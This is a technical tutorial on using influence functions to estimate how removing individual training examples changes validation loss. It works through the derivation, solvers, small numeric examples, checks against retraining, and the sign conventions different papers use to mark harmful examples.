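# Using influence functions to find training examples that harm generalisation

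## What it means for a training example to harm a model

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples were given slightly more or less weight. The technique comes from robust statistics, the study of how much unusual or faulty data can change an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to machine learning, where one use is to find training examples whose removal would improve a model's predictions.

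Large datasets often contain such examples. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) list the usual sources of anomalous training data, including measurement errors, wrong labels, population shifts and deliberate sabotage. Medical records can be especially messy, and a wrong prediction can have serious consequences for a patient. In *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare*, Valeriano, Kohan Marzagão and colleagues (2025) work with data from the Brazilian health system and filter problematic records out of the training set before fitting the final classifier. They also warn that such a filter can discard rare cases of clinical value, so it matters what the filter selects for.

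### Fitting, curvature and validation

A training example, or instance, is one input together with its label: a patient's record and whether the patient came back to hospital, say. A model turns inputs into predictions by means of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. A loss function $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ predicts the label of example $z$. Fitting the model to $n$ training examples means finding the parameters with the smallest average loss:

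$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$$

Logistic regression is a standard model for yes-or-no labels. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total $t$ through the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The output $p$ is the predicted probability that the label is 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a film review that a model predicts is positive with probability 0.70. The loss is 0.36 if the review is in fact positive and 1.2 if it is negative. The loss grows without bound as the probability of the correct label approaches zero.

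The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. For logistic regression, the slope with respect to the weight on feature $x_j$ is $(p-y)x_j$, the prediction error times the feature. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, all parameters start at zero, so $p=0.5$, and the example is a positive review containing three positive words and two negative ones. The slopes are −1.5 for the weight on positive words, −1.0 for the weight on negative words and −0.5 for the bias. All three are negative, so raising any of these parameters lowers the loss on this review. But raising the weight on negative words is the wrong direction for most reviews, so a genuine example can pull a parameter the wrong way. At the fitted parameters, the average gradient is zero because the pulls from all the examples cancel out. Deleting an example upsets that balance and moves the minimum.

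How far the parameters move when a training example is removed depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss for each pair of parameters, measures how quickly the slopes change as the parameters change. If the loss curves steeply, a small shift is enough to bring the average slope back to zero, but if it is nearly flat, the parameters may have to move a long way.

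A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. With one parameter, this means that the second derivative is never negative where it exists, and the graph is shaped like a bowl. A convex function can reach its minimum at more than one point. Suppose a model predicts the same number $c$ for every input, the training labels are 1 and 2, and the loss is the absolute error. Every $c$ from 1 to 2 then gives the minimum average loss of 0.5. Under squared error, only $c=1.5$ minimises the loss, because squared error is strictly convex here. A function is strictly convex if the line between any two points on its graph stays above the graph everywhere in between, and such a function has at most one minimum. The average loss of logistic regression is convex, and adding a penalty on the squared size of all the parameters makes it strictly convex.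 Koh and Liang assume strict convexity when they derive their method. One reason is that "the model refitted without this example" has to refer to a single model.

A low training loss is a poor guide to a model's quality, because the parameters were chosen to make it low. The validation loss is the model's average loss on labelled examples it was not fitted to, and it estimates how well the model generalises to new data. When data are too scarce to set some aside permanently for validation, k-fold cross-validation uses every example for both training and validation. The analyst splits the data into $k$ parts, fits the model on all but one, measures the loss on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once.

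### Harm as the result of a refit

Write $V(\theta)$ for the validation loss and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters after refitting without example $i$. The removal effect of the example is

$$V(\hat\theta_{-i}) - V(\hat\theta)$$

An example is harmful if this number is negative, meaning that the model predicts the validation set better when retrained without it. Statisticians call this procedure leave-one-out retraining. Hammoudeh and Lowd define the same difference for a single test example, and averaging it over a validation set gives the formula above. A training example can therefore worsen predictions for some validation examples and improve them for others, and the average determines whether it counts as harmful or helpful.

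Under this definition, whether an example is harmful depends on more than the example itself. We can check this by hand with the constant-prediction model, whose fitted value under squared error is the mean of the training labels. The table shows how deleting a training example with label 9 changes the validation loss, which here is the squared error on one validation label.

| Training labels | Fitted value | Validation label | Loss with the 9 | Loss after deleting it | Removal effect |
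|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 9 | mean, 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | −3.75 (harmful) |
| 1, 2, 9 | mean, 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | +1.25 (helpful) |
| 1, 2, 9, 9 | mean, 5.25 | 3 | 5.06 | 1 | −4.06 (harmful) |
| 1, 2, 9 | median, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 (helpful) |

With a validation label of 2, the training example labelled 9 is harmful because it raises the mean from 1.5 to 4. If the validation label is 3 instead, the same example is helpful, because 4 is closer to 3 than 1.5 is. Adding a second 9 to the training set makes either one harmful again, because the other already raises the mean above 3. If the model predicts the median instead of the mean (taking the midpoint when two labels remain), a single 9 is helpful even for a validation label of 2.

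Koh and Liang found the same dependence on the model when they used real images. They fitted two classifiers to 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish, then estimated which training pictures helped or hurt the prediction for one picture of a fish that both classifiers got right. One classifier was a support vector machine that in effect compared raw pixels. Similar-looking fish mostly helped its prediction, and dogs mostly hurt it. The other was a pretrained neural network with only its last layer refitted. Both dogs and fish could help or hurt its prediction, and some of the most helpful pictures were dogs.

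The harm a training example does can also depend on the rest of the training data, as in Koh and Liang's hospital case. They fitted logistic regression to the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. The data included only 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, leaving four children, three of them readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, picked at random, those four training records were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record. The three readmitted children's records hurt the prediction, and the fourth child's helped. The three harmful records had not been altered, and presumably became so damaging because the records that had outweighed them were gone.

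Ranking all the training examples exactly takes one refit per example, in addition to the original fit. *Influential Instances*, a textbook chapter on the subject, does this for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, which predicts the sex of penguins from their body measurements. The training set has 222 penguins, so the ranking takes 222 refits, which is manageable for a small model. For a model that takes a day to train on 1,000 examples, the chapter calculates that the refits would take almost three years. Cross-validation increases the number of refits, because with $k$ folds each example belongs to $k-1$ training sets. Five folds of a 1,000-example dataset therefore require 4,000 refits. The refits are independent and can run in parallel, and an analyst who stores the refitted models can score a new validation set without repeating them.

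Retraining takes even more computation when training is random, as it is for most neural networks. Two runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect of deleting one example, so the analyst has to average over many runs. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, halving the error takes about four times as many runs. A deterministic fit of a convex loss avoids this problem but still needs $n$ refits. Influence functions replace these refits with a calculation from the gradients and the Hessian at the trained model's parameters.

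### Harmful, mislabelled, hard and outlying

People who clean data often look for wrong labels, difficult cases or outliers, and hope that the harmful examples are among them. The categories overlap, but an example can fit any of these three descriptions without harming the model.

Harmful examples with correct labels are easy to find. When Koh and Liang fitted logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, many of the training images that raised the loss on a test image of a 7 were themselves 7s. They show one whose shape is, to the model, so unlike the test image that training on it lowers the probability of the right answer. A mislabelled example can also reduce the loss. Suppose that the 9 in the table's second row is a typing error for 0. Correcting it would move the mean from 4 to 1 and raise the validation loss from 1 to 4. That is a poor reason to keep a known error, but a ranking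 by harm will not flag it.

Hardness is how likely an example is to be misclassified. Valeriano and colleagues measure instance hardness by fitting several kinds of model, averaging the probabilities they give to the example's correct label, and subtracting the average from 1. If three models give the correct label probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the hardness is 0.8. Averaging makes the score depend less on any one model, whereas harm is specific to one model and one validation set. A hard example can also be helpful. Koh and Liang did not compute hardness for the hospital data, but a classifier that has learnt from three of the children that children return to hospital would probably misclassify the fourth. The fourth child's record was nevertheless helpful, because it resembled the misclassified child in the test set.

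An outlier lies far from the other data in its input, its label or both. A single outlier can ruin a fit by least squares, the method that minimises squared error. In an illustration that Hammoudeh and Lowd adapt from an older textbook, the data follow the line $y=2x$ except for one point at $x=5$, $y=1.2$, where the line would give 10. This point tilts the fitted line so far that it predicts all the training labels badly. *Influential Observations*, a chapter of an online regression text, compares points with typical and extreme values of $x$ and $y$ and finds that only the point extreme in both has much effect on the line. But such a point must also lie far from the trend. If the other points lie exactly on $y=2x$, deleting a point at $x=50$, $y=100$ doesn't change the fitted line, even though that point is far from all the others.

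The point that fits a regression worst is not always the one that most affects its estimates. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, shows this with a standard dataset on employment from 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 fits worst, judged by its residual (the gap between actual and predicted value) relative to that residual's standard error, but deleting 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, moves the estimates most. Cook's measure of this movement is 0.61 for 1951 and 0.23 for 1956. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, also treat outliers and excessively influential points as separate things to look for. An influential point is not necessarily harmful, though. Cook's measure is a squared distance, so it is never negative and does not show whether deleting a point improves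 or worsens predictions.

### From deleting an observation to re-weighting it

The idea of slightly reducing an observation's weight, instead of leaving it out, goes back at least to *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), a Bell Laboratories memorandum. The ordinary jackknife gives each observation a weight of zero in turn, recomputes an estimate, and uses the spread of the results to judge the estimate's variance and bias. Jaeckel lowered the weight by a tiny amount and took the limit, which replaces the refits with a derivative. For estimates that solve an equation, the memorandum already contains the one-parameter form of the formula in use today. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) made essentially the same derivative a general tool for studying how robust an estimator is. Cook (1977) returned to whole deletions and showed that, for least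 squares, their exact effects can be calculated from a single fit instead of $n+1$ regressions. Logistic regression has no such exact shortcut. In *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, Pregibon (1981) warned that its fits are extremely sensitive to outlying labels and extreme inputs, and built diagnostics from quantities that the fitting program already produces. These diagnostics follow Cook's idea but, according to SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, use a one-step estimate instead of a full refit. Much of this early work used tiny datasets; Koh and Liang cite one from 1980 with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Their own 2017 test on handwritten digits used 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters, and estimated how much each example raised or lowered the loss on a chosen test image.

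## Calculating an example's influence on validation loss

Deleting a training example lowers its weight in the average training loss from $1/n$ to zero. Koh and Liang consider adding a tiny amount $\epsilon$ to the example's weight and ask how fast the refitted model's validation loss changes with $\epsilon$. They use calculus to find this rate from the original fit alone, then multiply it by the full change in weight, $-1/n$, to estimate the effect of removing the example.

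### Deriving the formula

Write $R(\theta)$ for the average training loss, which has its minimum at $\hat\theta$. Up-weighting example $z_i$ by $\epsilon$ adds one term to this objective, and the refitted parameters become

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon} = \arg\min_\theta \; \{R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_i,\theta)\}$$

At the minimum of a smooth function the gradient is zero, so the refitted parameters satisfy

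$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

This condition is exact, but the unknown $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ appears inside both gradients, and for logistic regression there is generally no way to isolate it by algebra. When $\epsilon$ is small, though, $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ lies close to the known $\hat\theta$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent at a known point, is then accurate. Let $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ be the change in the parameters, $g_i = \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ the example's gradient at the original fit, and $H$ the Hessian there. The expansion is

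$$0 \approx \left[\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon g_i\right] + \left[H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z_i,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta$$

Two of the four terms drop out. The first, $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$, is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimises $R$. The last is a product of two small quantities, $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$, so it vanishes faster than the others as $\epsilon$ shrinks. That leaves $H\Delta \approx -\epsilon g_i$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ and taking the limit gives the rate at which the parameters move:

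$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1} g_i$$

The vector $-g_i$ points in the direction that lowers the loss on $z_i$ fastest, and the inverse Hessian converts it into a change in the parameters by accounting for the curvature of the training loss. Koh and Liang assume that the training loss curves upwards in every direction at $\hat\theta$, which guarantees that the inverse exists. They describe their derivation as not fully rigorous. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) justifies the same derivative with the implicit function theorem, which guarantees under strong convexity that the refitted parameters change smoothly with $\epsilon$.

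The last step is the chain rule. The validation loss $V$ depends on $\epsilon$ only through the parameters, so its rate of change is its own gradient times the rate at which the parameters move. Writing $g_V$ for the gradient of $V$ at $\hat\theta$, the influence value of example $i$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_i = \left.\frac{dV(\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\,g_V^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

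Koh and Liang give the formula for the loss on one test example. *HyperINF* (2024) gives the version for a whole validation set, where $g_V$ is the average of the validation examples' gradients. The two versions agree because the influence on an average loss is the average of the influences on the individual losses. A positive value means that the validation loss rises as the training example's weight increases (*DataInf*, 2023). Some papers use the opposite sign, including *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

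To estimate the effect of removal, set $\epsilon = -1/n$. The up-weighted objective then becomes the sum of the other $n-1$ losses divided by $n$, which has the same minimum as their average. The estimated removal effect is therefore

$$V(\hat\theta_{-i}) - V(\hat\theta) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{I}_i$$

The influence value is the exact derivative of validation loss with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$. Using it to estimate the effect of removing an example is an approximation, because it assumes the loss changes linearly between $\epsilon=0$ and $\epsilon=-1/n$. This interval shrinks as the number of training examples, $n$, grows.

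If training penalises the size of the parameters, the influence calculation depends on how the penalty is applied. Koh and Liang include it in $L$, so each example carries an equal share, and deleting one doesn't change the balance between the average loss and the penalty. Some software instead adds a fixed penalty to the sum of the losses. Deleting an example then leaves the whole penalty in place, so the penalty belongs in $H$ but not in $g_i$.

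### What each factor does in logistic regression

In logistic regression the gradient of an example is its prediction error times its features, $(p_i-y_i)x_i$, if the bias counts as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1. For a single validation example $v$, the influence value becomes

$$\mathcal{I}_i = -(p_v-y_v)\,(p_i-y_i)\; x_v^\top H^{-1} x_i, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n p_j(1-p_j)\,x_j x_j^\top$$

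where $x_j x_j^\top$ is the matrix of products of every pair of features (a penalty would add its own curvature to $H$).

The factor $p_i-y_i$ gives poorly fitted examples more weight. The error has size 0.01 when the model gives an example's correct label a probability of 0.99, and 0.90 when the probability is 0.10, so the second example has 90 times as much influence as the first if their features are the same. Koh and Liang note that outliers can therefore dominate the parameters. Similarly, $p_v-y_v$ is small for validation examples that the model predicts confidently and correctly. These contribute little to $g_V$, so the ones it gets wrong largely determine the ranking.

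The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. Changing a parameter to fit one example better usually worsens the fit to others, and the more sharply their losses curve in that direction, the less the parameter moves. If a feature is zero for nearly every example, there is little resistance to changing its weight. Examples with confident predictions also add little resistance, because the curvature of their loss in logistic regression is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ but only about 0.01 when $p=0.99$.

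In the hospital case, for example, only four children were left in the training data, so few records constrained the weight on the indicator for being a child. Calculating how the influence values respond to small changes in the features showed that this indicator contributed heavily to the four records' influence. Inspecting the fitted weights would not have revealed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the child indicator.

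Koh and Liang also tested whether the formula needs both the training error and the inverse Hessian. They used their classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s and one test image of a 7, and plotted the training images' full influence values against versions of the formula with one or both factors missing. Without the training error, the formula gave large values to many images that should have had almost no influence. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every training 1 harmful, although many of the truly harmful images were 7s. With both factors removed, the formula was just a scaled measure of pixel overlap, which tracked the full values poorly. Other test images gave similar results.

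The failure without the inverse Hessian follows from the formula. Pixel values are never negative, so the product $x_v^\top x_i$ cannot be negative either, and the labels alone decide the sign. The inverse Hessian can reverse it. Take a model with only two pixels, which tend to be dark together in the training images, and suppose that

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.10 & 0.08 \\ 0.08 & 0.10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 27.8 & -22.2 \\ -22.2 & 27.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

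Let the validation image be $x_v=(1,0)$ and a training image with the same label be $x_i=(0.5,1)$. The training image is harmful, even though the plain dot product of the two images is 0.5, which would make it helpful. The difference comes from the inverse Hessian, since $H^{-1}x_i$ is about $(-8.3,\,16.7)$. If the shared label is 1, up-weighting the training image lowers the weight on the first pixel and raises the weight on the second, because the image is dark in the second pixel and paler in the first than the usual pattern would suggest. The validation image is dark only in the first pixel, so its predicted probability of the correct label falls.

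### The procedure, with eight patients

The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit the model until the average training gradient is practically zero. Deleting one example disturbs that gradient by only $g_i/n$, so any leftover gradient should be much smaller than this. Otherwise a later comparison with refitted models will mix the effect of the deletion with the effect of finishing the training.
2. Compute the validation gradient $g_V$. For logistic regression, this is the average of $(p_v-y_v)x_v$ over the validation examples.
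3. Solve the linear system $Hs=g_V$ for the vector $s$, which has one entry per parameter.
4. For each training example, compute $\mathcal{I}_i=-s^\top g_i$. Divide by $-n$ to estimate the removal effect.

Working from the validation side saves most of the computation. Computing $H^{-1}g_i$ directly would take one linear solve per training example, but because the Hessian is symmetric, a single solve for $s$ can be reused for all of them. The fourth step still needs every training example's gradient. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that for neural networks this requires a backward pass over the whole training set, which can be a substantial part of the computation. For logistic regression, the step only requires multiplying the dot product $s^\top x_i$ by the prediction error for each example.

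The sum of the influence values also provides a simple check on the arithmetic. If the model has no penalty, or if each example's loss includes its share of the penalty, the training gradients sum to zero at the fitted parameters, so the influence values must too, apart from numerical error.

The influence values can come from a different model than the one that makes the final predictions. Valeriano and colleagues compute them with logistic regression because its loss is differentiable and convex and it has relatively few parameters. Their final classifier is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

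In a small worked example, the training set has eight patients, six labelled positive and two labelled negative. The model is a logistic regression with a bias and no features, so it predicts the same probability of a positive label for every patient. The best fit is the share of positives, $p=0.75$, which corresponds to a bias of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The validation set is one further positive patient, whose loss is $-\ln 0.75 \approx 0.288$.

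The validation gradient is $0.75-1=-0.25$. The Hessian is a single number, $0.75\times0.25=0.1875$, and its inverse is 5.33. The third step multiplies the inverse by the gradient to give $s=5.33\times(-0.25)=-1.33$. The remaining values and the results of refitting the model follow.

| | A negative patient | A positive patient |
|---|---|---|
| Training gradient, $p-y$ | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Influence value, $-s\,g_i$ | +1.0 | −0.33 |
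| Predicted removal effect, $-\mathcal{I}_i/8$ | −0.125 | +0.042 |
| Share of positives after deletion | 6/7 | 5/7 |
| Exact removal effect | −0.134 | +0.049 |

The influence values pass the check because two values of +1.0 and six of −0.33 sum to zero. Both predictions have the right sign but are too small, by about 6% for a negative patient and 15% for a positive one.

The error is smaller for the negative patient partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. Removing that patient raises the bias by 0.69, but the formula predicts 0.50, partly because $H$ still includes the deleted patient's curvature. The formula also treats the validation loss as a straight line with slope −0.25, although the loss flattens out as the bias rises. It therefore overstates the benefit of each unit of increase, which makes up for most of the shortfall. Removing a positive patient lowers the bias by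 0.18, against a prediction of 0.17. The validation loss gets steeper as the bias falls, so the straight line understates the damage, and the two errors add up.

With 600 positive and 200 negative patients, the influence values would be the same, because the fitted probability is still 0.75. The predicted effect of deleting a negative patient would be −0.00125, and the exact effect is −0.0012508. Making the dataset 100 times as large makes the effect about 100 times smaller and the error about 10,000 times smaller. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proves a similar pattern for logistic regression with normally distributed features. For a fixed number of parameters, its bounds imply that the error in the estimated parameters shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$. The typical movement of the parameters shrinks only as $1/n$, so the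 estimate improves relative to the effect it predicts.

### Solving the linear system

Solving for $s$ takes a single division when the model has one parameter, but with thousands of parameters it can require more computation than any other step. There are three main ways to solve for $s$.

The direct method is to build the Hessian and invert it, which Koh and Liang estimate takes about $np^2+p^3$ operations for $n$ examples and $p$ parameters. For a model the size of the hospital one, that is roughly 330 million operations, which an ordinary laptop can do within about a second. Their ten-class digit model has 7,840 parameters, which raises the count to nearly four trillion operations. Its Hessian has 61 million entries and takes up about half a gigabyte at eight bytes each. That is still feasible, but with a million parameters, the Hessian alone would take up eight terabytes.

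**Conjugate gradients.** This method never builds the matrix. It uses the fact that the solution of $Hs=g_V$ is also the lowest point of a quadratic bowl:

$$s = \arg\min_t \left\{\tfrac{1}{2}t^\top H t - g_V^\top t\right\}$$

The slope of the bowl at $t$ is $Ht-g_V$, which is zero exactly where $t$ solves the system. The algorithm moves downhill through a series of directions, chosen so that a step in one does not undo the progress made in the others. Each iteration needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector. For logistic regression without a penalty, this product is

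$$Ht = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n p_j(1-p_j)\,(x_j^\top t)\,x_j$$

For logistic regression, multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes one pass through the data and about $np$ operations. For other smooth models, Pearlmutter's 1994 technique computes the same product with about as much computation as a gradient. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses conjugate gradients with a regularised logistic loss to estimate what individual documents and data sources contribute to a model.

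In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradients reach the solution after at most $p$ iterations. Running all $p$ would take about $np^2$ operations, as many as building the Hessian, so the method saves time only when far fewer iterations are enough. According to Koh and Liang, this is often the case. The analyst can check the approximate solution $s$ by computing $Hs-g_V$, which should be close to zero.

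**Stochastic estimation.** Each iteration of conjugate gradients goes through the whole training set, which is slow when $n$ is large. The stochastic method uses one randomly chosen example per step. It relies on a matrix version of the geometric series:

$$H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots$$

With a single parameter and a curvature of 0.5, the series is $1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$, which is indeed $1/0.5$. Koh and Liang turn the series into a recursion. They start with $u_0=g_V$, draw a random training example $z_k$ at each step, and compute

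$$u_j = g_V + \left(I-\nabla^2L(z_k,\hat\theta)\right)u_{j-1}$$

The Hessian of one random example equals the full Hessian on average, so the average result approaches $s$ as the number of steps grows. Averaging the results of several runs reduces the noise. With $r$ runs of $t$ steps each, estimating $s$ takes about $rtp$ operations, and the dot products in the fourth step add another $np$.

The series converges only if the curvature is not too large. Koh and Liang assume that no example's loss has a curvature above 1 in any direction, and scale the loss down if one does. The series also converges slowly in flat directions. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001, the sum reaches only 63% of its final value after 1,000 steps. Stopping early therefore shrinks the estimate most in the flattest directions. Wang and colleagues describe this as an unintended form of damping, which normally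 means adding a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that it can be inverted. In their experiments with neural networks, the flat directions were essential for good influence estimates.

| Method | Operations to find $s$ | Extra memory | What the analyst has to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solution | $np^2+p^3$ | $p^2$ | nothing |
| Conjugate gradients | $np$ per iteration | a few vectors of length $p$ | when to stop |
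| Stochastic estimation | $p$ per step, $rt$ steps | a few vectors of length $p$ | scaling, steps and repeats |

Koh and Liang found stochastic estimation significantly faster than conjugate gradients. On the ten-class digits they used 10 repeats of 5,000 steps, or 50,000 single-example products, while a single iteration of conjugate gradients on the same data needs 55,000. But *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the method as computationally demanding for deep networks, because it often needs thousands of iterations, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient. For a logistic regression with up to a few thousand parameters, the direct solution is usually best because it needs no tuning and leaves almost no solver error.

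With the direct solution, scoring further validation sets also takes little extra computation, because the analyst can factorise the Hessian once and reuse it. The iterative methods must start again for each new $g_V$. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that with many separate test cases, repeated solves can take longer than retraining, since the retrained models can be reused for every test case. Using a single average validation loss avoids this problem because it needs only one solve.

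For large language models, even the iterative methods are usually too slow, so researchers replace the Hessian with something simpler. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three replacements on models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The crudest is the identity matrix, which amounts to leaving the Hessian out, as in the digit test. How the Hessian is approximated can greatly affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of retraining a convolutional network, a type often used for images. A common approximation to the Hessian gave a rank correlation of 0.25. When they used the same approximation to guide every step of an iterative solver, so that it converged faster, the correlation rose to 0.6. Both figures are for influence scores averaged over several trained networks.

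### Checking the estimates against retraining

Koh and Liang tested the formula for logistic regression by deleting training examples. Their model sorted images of handwritten digits into ten classes and had one weight per class for each of the 784 pixels, or 7,840 parameters in total. They fitted it to 55,000 images with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, using L-BFGS, a standard optimiser for smooth functions. They picked a test image that the model misclassified and computed the influence of every training image on its loss. For each of the 500 training images with the largest influence in either direction, they deleted the image, refitted the model, and compared the change in the test loss with the prediction $-\mathcal{I}_i/n$.

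The predicted and actual changes matched closely when conjugate gradients solved the linear system exactly. The stochastic method was also accurate with 10 repeats. With a single repeat, its estimates were noisier but still identified the most influential images. Koh and Liang report that the pattern also held beyond this one test image.

This test is good evidence that the formula estimates large effects accurately, which matters most to someone deciding what to delete. It is weaker evidence that the formula finds every image with a large effect, because the formula selected the 500 images tested, less than 1% of the training set. The test could not reveal an image with a large real effect but a small influence value.

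Bae and colleagues chose their deletions at random instead. They fitted logistic regression with a similar penalty to two small medical datasets, one on cancer and one on diabetes, and refitted each model 20 times, leaving out a different example each time. They compared the refitted models' outputs on the training data with those that influence functions predicted, and split the discrepancy into five possible sources, including incomplete training and solver error. All five were very small. Twenty deletions per dataset are too few to rule out rare failures, but the result agrees with Koh and Liang's without relying on the formula to choose the examples.

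## Reading the sign to find harmful examples

To clean a dataset, an analyst sorts the training examples by influence value and deletes from the harmful end. The harmful end may be the most positive or the most negative values, depending on the paper or program that supplied the formula. An analyst who confuses the two deletes the examples that help the model most.

### Where the minus sign comes from

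Koh and Liang's formula, derived above, describes adding weight to an example, so a harmful record has a positive score. Cleaning takes weight away, and a formula for removal gives the same record a negative score.

The order of subtraction can reverse the sign again. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, call the choice of sign arbitrary. They note that Koh and Liang subtract the old loss from the new, while TracIn, a 2020 method that uses gradients from several points during training, subtracts the new from the old. They use Koh and Liang's order, but their scores have the opposite sign to Koh and Liang's because they measure the effect of removing an example instead of up-weighting it.

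Several other papers score the effect of removing or down-weighting an example. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) defines influence as the estimated change in the parameters after dropping an example, and mentions in a footnote that up-weighting gives the opposite sign. A change in parameters doesn't by itself show whether an example is harmful, but multiplying it by the validation gradient gives an estimated change in validation loss. *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (Nahin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reduces an example's weight and scores the effect on each class separately. *Learning More From Less* (Haddad and Ghosh, 2019) estimates the effect of dropping examples from the training data of a document search system. The documentation of pyDVL, a software library that computes influence values, describes examples with positive values as useful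 and those with negative values as harmful.

| Source | What the score describes | A positive score means | Harmful end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang, formula | adding weight | harmful | highest |
| Koh and Liang, hospital case and some plots | minus the formula | helpful | lowest |
| Rubinstein and Hopkins, after multiplying by the validation gradient | removal | helpful | lowest |
| Ye and colleagues, standard formula | removal | helpful | lowest |
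| Nahin and colleagues | removing weight, class by class | helpful | lowest |
| Haddad and Ghosh | removal | helpful | lowest |
| pyDVL | usefulness | helpful | lowest |

### A published score with an unclear direction

Valeriano and colleagues are hard to place in this table because two of their statements, taken literally, conflict. They write down Koh and Liang's formula, in which positive means harmful, and then flip the sign to represent removal. After the flip, a high score should mean that removing the example raises the validation loss, so the example is helpful. But they say that higher values indicate greater harm.

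Their other steps don't resolve the conflict. They multiply the scores by the validation fold's loss, which is positive, and rescale them to run from 0 to 1, which preserves their order. Rescaling also makes a mistake harder to spot, because it leaves no negative scores.

Both statements could be true if the program started from a different formula. Ye and colleagues, like Nahin and colleagues, leave out the leading minus sign and compute $g_V^\top H^{-1} g_i$, which is positive for helpful examples. Flipping the sign of that product would give harmful examples the highest scores, as Valeriano and colleagues say. If they instead flipped the sign of the formula printed in their paper and then deleted the highest-scoring examples, they removed the most helpful ones.

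They name a public code repository, RefineAI. The sign of the product in its scoring step and the end of the list that its filter deletes would together show which reading is correct. The written description and the results are consistent with both. On three benchmark datasets, they picked the amount of filtering that minimised a cost, once for each of two ways of rejecting uncertain predictions. With influence scores, deleting nothing was best in four of the six cases, whereas with instance hardness it was always better to delete something. This pattern could come from a reversed ranking, but also from a correct ranking of data with little to gain from deletion, or from logistic regression scores that don't carry over to the final XGBoost classifier.

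### Testing the sign by refitting

An analyst can find the harmful end of any ranking without reading the code that produced it:

1. Delete a few examples from the end that is supposed to be harmful, refit the model, and measure the validation loss.
2. Restore them, delete the same number from the opposite end, and refit again.
3. Do the same with several random selections of equal size.

If the sign is right, the loss falls after the first deletion and rises after the second, and the random deletions usually give a loss in between. If the first two results are swapped, the ranking is reversed. In the worked example with eight patients, one deletion from each end was enough to confirm the sign.

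The test should use the validation set that produced the scores, because the scores are predictions about the loss on that set. A fall in this loss confirms the sign but tends to overstate the benefit, since the analyst chose the deletions to lower that loss. The benefit should therefore be measured on fresh data. If training is random, the differences in loss also have to be larger than those between repeated runs on the same data.

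Testing both ends of the ranking matters because a bad result at one end is not enough to diagnose a reversed sign. Kocijan and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on parts of SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. They chose the parts by their influence on the validation set of MNLI, a similar collection. Performance on that validation set dropped sharply when they trained on the highest-scored examples, and by a similar amount when they trained on the lowest-scored ones. The middle of the ranking did about as well as a random selection, or slightly better, but no selection beat the full set. Someone who had tested only one end might have concluded that the sign was reversed, flipped it and got the same poor result. The study is weak evidence about logistic regression, because it used a large neural network and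 kept small parts of the ranking instead of deleting a few examples.

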